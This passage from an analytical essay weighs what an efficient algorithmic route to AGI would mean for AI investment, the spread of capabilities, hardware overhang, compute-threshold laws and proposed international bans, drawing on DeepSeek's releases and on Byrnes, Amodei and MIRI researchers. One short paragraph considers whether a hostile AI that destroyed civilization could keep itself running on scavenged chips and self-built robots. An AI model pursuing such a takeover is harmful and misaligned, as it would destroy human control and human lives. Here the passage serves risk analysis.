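The 2 percent yearly chance of a breakthrough is invented, and history doesn't narrow it down much. Six years without a breakthrough would happen 53 percent of the time if the true chance were 10 percent a year, and 89 percent of the time if it were 2 percent. The lack of a breakthrough since 2020 therefore favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

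## What an efficient route would do to investment, access and regulation

The effects of an efficient method would depend on how much it improved with more computation. A more efficient version of present methods would reach a given ability with less computation, but developers could still get better models by using more. An entirely new method might run a human-level mind on one gaming card and a much cleverer one in a data centre. Or its gains might level off, so that a mind running on a thousand cards was hardly better than one running on a single card.

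Data centres would stay valuable as long as more computation brought better results. A new method could ruin some companies by making their trained models obsolete, but their chips would still be useful unless the method suited a different kind of chip.

Only a method that levelled off could make large data centres unnecessary for AI. Even that method would have to need very little computation, because a data centre can run many copies of the same mind. If each of the world's 8 billion people had a human-level assistant, running them all at Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s each would take about 800 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the 1.5e7 FLOP/s of a 1995 Pentium, it would take about 120.

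Ability seems unlikely to level off completely, since most kinds of thinking benefit from considering more possibilities. But usefulness can level off before ability does. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, after which further improvement hardly mattered.

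### What happened after DeepSeek

The nearest thing to an experiment began in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on some tasks. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which would cost $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama's performance as no better than V3's.

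DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and test runs. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, worth roughly $1 billion, so its total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. Outside estimates for V3 range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

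The amount of computation DeepSeek reported is plausible, though, and consistent with known scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used those laws to predict that training a model of V3's design on a similar amount of text would take 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which added training in step-by-step reasoning to its earlier model, V3. That training cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. That day Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17 percent and the company lost $593 billion in market value, Wall Street's largest one-day loss, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia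 posts record market-cap loss*. The economist Brian Jacobsen told reporters that a cheaper method could reduce demand for chips, power and large data centres.

V3's training cost had been public for about a month by then, so investors may have paid attention only when the assistant became popular.

Demand did not fall. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), as of October Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Investors have since begun to worry for a different reason. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day that month, after reporting their quarterly results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) links the fall to doubts about whether such heavy spending on AI will pay off. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion from investors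 and Meta plans to raise $95 billion, so more people would lose money if the data centres lost their value.

One case can't show much, because nobody knows what the four companies would have spent without DeepSeek, and their plans also reflect fast-growing sales of cloud services. V3 was also a cheaper version of present methods, and perhaps not an unusually cheap one. Amodei estimates that training costs for a given ability were already falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the leading American models by a margin equivalent to about a factor of two in computation. On those estimates, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. If DeepSeek was only following the trend, it is weak evidence of what would happen if costs fell far below it.

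### Why cheaper AI can need more chips

Suppose an answer from an AI system takes a tenth of the computation it used to, and its price falls in proportion. If people then ask for five times as many answers, the world needs half as many chips, but if they ask for 20 times as many answers, it needs twice as many chips. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal.

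Developers can also use the savings to train better models. In an illustration by Amodei, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. A twofold gain in efficiency would let a company reach 40 percent for $5 million, or about 46 percent if it still spent the full $10 million. Amodei expects companies to keep spending the full amount as long as a smarter model is worth more than the money saved.

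Both explanations assume that people want more of what AI can do. Demand can level off, since a household with cheap electric light doesn't make its rooms a hundred times brighter. But human-level AI would have a larger market than light bulbs, because it could do nearly any intellectual job. Byrnes notes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that in 2023 anyone could rent eight A100 chips for less than $10 an hour. He thinks minds like von Neumann's would transform the world at that price, even if running them turned out to cost ten times as much.

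### Who is paying for efficient methods

Much of the money for efficiency research comes from the companies that also pay for the largest data centres. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes efficiency gains as a natural part of AI development, which leading American companies pursue all the time. According to Amodei, every leading developer regularly finds improvements, many of which reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and very occasionally one by a factor of 10. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, funds DeepSeek. All of these companies are mainly making present methods more efficient.

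Some smaller companies are working on different methods. Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, co-founded Ndea in 2025 to combine deep learning with a search for short programs. Sapient and Unizen AI have their own methods, but their published results cover only a few kinds of puzzle and one set of research tasks. V3 was a far more convincing demonstration because anyone could download it and try it on their own work.

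### Small developers and large ones

When training becomes more efficient, a small developer can do what only a large one could do before. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The large developer also benefits, because the same budget now trains a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

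Suppose a new ability costs $1 billion to train, and three developers have $1 billion, $10 million and $10,000. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the price of computation halves every two years, the cost falls about 4.2-fold a year. The second developer can afford the ability after a little over three years and the third after eight. By then, $1 billion buys the first developer 100,000 times as much effective compute, so it has probably found other abilities that nobody else can afford.

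This gives governments some warning. Dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons, would usually appear first at a few large companies, which could look for them and help prepare defences before they spread. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the warning may be shorter than calculated, since a company might publish its model or a spy might steal it. Small developers can also catch up with large ones if performance reaches a ceiling.

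The sudden discovery of an efficient method could remove the warning. If someone found and published a way to cut the cost of the ability from $1 billion to $10,000, all three developers could have it at once.

A large company might not be the first to find an efficient route. Byrnes points out that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a university group or a startup might discover a method with a much better scaling law. He thinks that group might first try to reach human level on the computers it already had, instead of adapting the method to the world's largest cluster.

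Byrnes argues that small developers' AI would matter even if large companies always had something better, because some dangers depend on what a system can do in absolute terms. If a human-level AI could design and release a deadly pandemic, it could do so whether or not a cleverer AI existed elsewhere. The owners of the cleverer AI would have to use it to protect everyone, and they might not try or might not agree on how. Byrnes compares this with research that makes viruses more dangerous, which capable governments have failed to ban.

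Pilz and colleagues partly agree. They think better models could often defend against weaker ones, for example by finding security flaws in software first. But even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Large companies might keep their lead and still be unable to protect people from such a toxin.

Expensive training would delay the spread of general intelligence, but the running cost would determine how many people could eventually use it. Byrnes expects that the parameters of a trained AGI would sooner or later turn up on the dark web. People could then retrain it for their own purposes with far less computation than its developer had used.

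### Hardware overhang

The computers that a newly discovered program could run on already exist. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that chipmakers have sold or delivered AI chips with the capacity of more than 15 million H100s. An H100 performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, so at Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s per mind the total is

15,000,000 × 1e15 ÷ 1e14 = 150 million human-speed copies

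A copy could work all 168 hours of the week, so 150 million copies could work as many hours as 630 million full-time workers. The number of copies depends heavily on the running cost.

| Running cost per mind | Basis | Copies on 15 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5e7 FLOP/s | 1995 Pentium | 1,000 trillion |
| 1e14 FLOP/s | Byrnes | 150 million |
| 1e15 FLOP/s | Carlsmith's more-likely-than-not figure | 15 million |
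| 1e17 FLOP/s | Top of Carlsmith's range for the brain | 150,000 |

These figures assume that every chip runs at full speed and has enough memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so ten separate minds sharing one would get 8 gigabytes each, less than even Byrnes's original estimate of what a person stores. Copies of the same mind could share most of their knowledge and separately store only what each had learned since it was copied. On Cannell's figures, which average about one processor per mind, the stock would run about 15 million copies.

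The chips are also already in use, and a few companies hold most of them. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Those five could run over 100 million of the 150 million copies if they used their chips for nothing else. Some suitable chips are outside data centres. Byrnes reports that Nvidia had apparently sold 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly to people with gaming PCs. He estimates that each could run one mind at slightly below human speed.

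Some people conclude that discovering AGI early would be safer. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that an earlier arrival would make coordination easier and a slow transition more likely, because fewer spare chips would exist. The world's AI computing capacity did triple in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Byrnes replies that if his estimate is right, it is already too late for this argument to matter much. On that estimate, even a third of today's capacity could run 50 million copies of an AGI.

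Byrnes asks whether a hostile AI would have a reason to keep human industry going. The answer could depend on how many chips the AI needs to run. If each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips to control it, an AI that destroyed civilization would soon run out of working hardware. If one chip were enough, a single robot might build a second from scrap, and the two could go on to build more.

### Rules that count computation

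Several laws require extra oversight for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess that risk and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 1e26 FLOP. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

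Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP, which is above all three thresholds. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* puts DeepSeek-V3 at about 3e24 FLOP, below all three. Byrnes's figures for a human upbringing come to 6e22 FLOP, about 1/170 of the EU threshold. Specialized models can need even less computation. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, at 1e20 FLOP, and think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

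A fixed threshold also covers less of what it originally covered over time. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a model that needs C operations today will need C ÷ gⁿ after n years. For each threshold, the table gives the computation that would be enough in five years to match what a model at that threshold can do today. The bottom row is a limit that researchers at MIRI have proposed.

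| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Same ability after 5 years, threefold a year | Same ability after 5 years, tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | 1e26 | 4e23 | 1e21 |
| EU AI Act | 1e25 | 4e22 | 1e20 |
| MIRI researchers' proposed ban | 1e24 | 4e21 | 1e19 |

If some of the gains appear only at large scale, small models will improve more slowly than this. But the rules count only the computation used in training, and developers can also make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer each time someone uses it.

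Lawmakers planned for some of this. The European Commission can change its threshold as algorithms improve and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California requires a yearly review of its definitions. But a run of 4e22 FLOP costs less than $60,000 at $2 per chip-hour, with H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, so if the threshold were that low, regulators would have to supervise university departments and small businesses as well as a few large companies.

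The thresholds should still identify the most advanced models for as long as those models take the most computation. Pilz and colleagues support overseeing large developers for this reason, at least for a time. But the thresholds get worse every year at controlling who has a particular ability, and an efficient new method could suddenly make them ineffective for that purpose.

Export controls have a similar weakness. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but DeepSeek still produced a competitive model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even very effective hardware controls can't halt progress completely. Critics also say that the controls force Chinese companies to become more efficient. RAND rejects this, because American companies seek efficiency without that pressure. Amodei argues that efficiency makes the controls more important, since a country with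 millions of chips can use every new method on a larger scale. His argument works if results keep improving with more computation. If a method stopped improving beyond a few chips, export controls couldn't keep it from a determined country.

### Limits on chips and research

People who want to prevent superintelligence altogether have proposed much stricter limits. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The fuller plan by MIRI researchers comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced these rules:

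- Nobody may train a model with more than 1e24 FLOP.
- Training with between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Researchers may not work on methods that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

The reason for the ban on research is that training keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run of 1e24 FLOP five years from now would match one of 2.4e26 FLOP today, about half the computation used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them. They worry more about sudden advances, because these might come with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the required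 computation by a factor of 7.2.

They also admit that their agreement would not survive a successful alternative to deep learning, which they expect to need far less computation. By Byrnes's estimates, 16 H100s at full speed could do the 6e22 operations of a human upbringing in about 43 days, and could then run 160 copies of the resulting system at human speed. The draft would require approval for the training run, but the run could take place on equipment that nobody was monitoring.

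So if an efficient route exists, the agreement depends almost entirely on stopping people from finding it. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that approved training runs used only known methods. This might work for improvements to deep learning, where the experts are easy to identify. The plan is less convincing for a method that doesn't yet exist, because nobody knows which skills are needed to discover it. The draft would let governments extend the ban to other approaches, but only once they looked likely to succeed.

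Many people would object to such a ban even if it worked. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that their plan would give up useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. But they think the present course is worse, because if a company controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people could hold enormous power. They also concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

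A stricter approach would limit the power of all computers, including those at home. Because people can link small computers together, the limit would have to be far below the minimum for general intelligence. If 1,000 home computers could work as one, each could have at most a thousandth of that minimum. On Byrnes's estimate of 1e14 FLOP/s, the limit would be 1e11 FLOP/s per machine, less than an ordinary laptop can do. On Yudkowsky's guess that a 1995 home computer would be enough, it would be about 15,000 operations per second, and governments would have to remove nearly every computer in the world.

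Nobody knows where a safe limit lies. Even the desktop computers of the 1990s may not be safe, although millions of programmers have had machines at least that powerful for decades and none has produced a general intelligence. In 1994 the same kind of evidence would have suggested that no desktop computer could match Kasparov at chess, but the Stockfish test indicates that one could.
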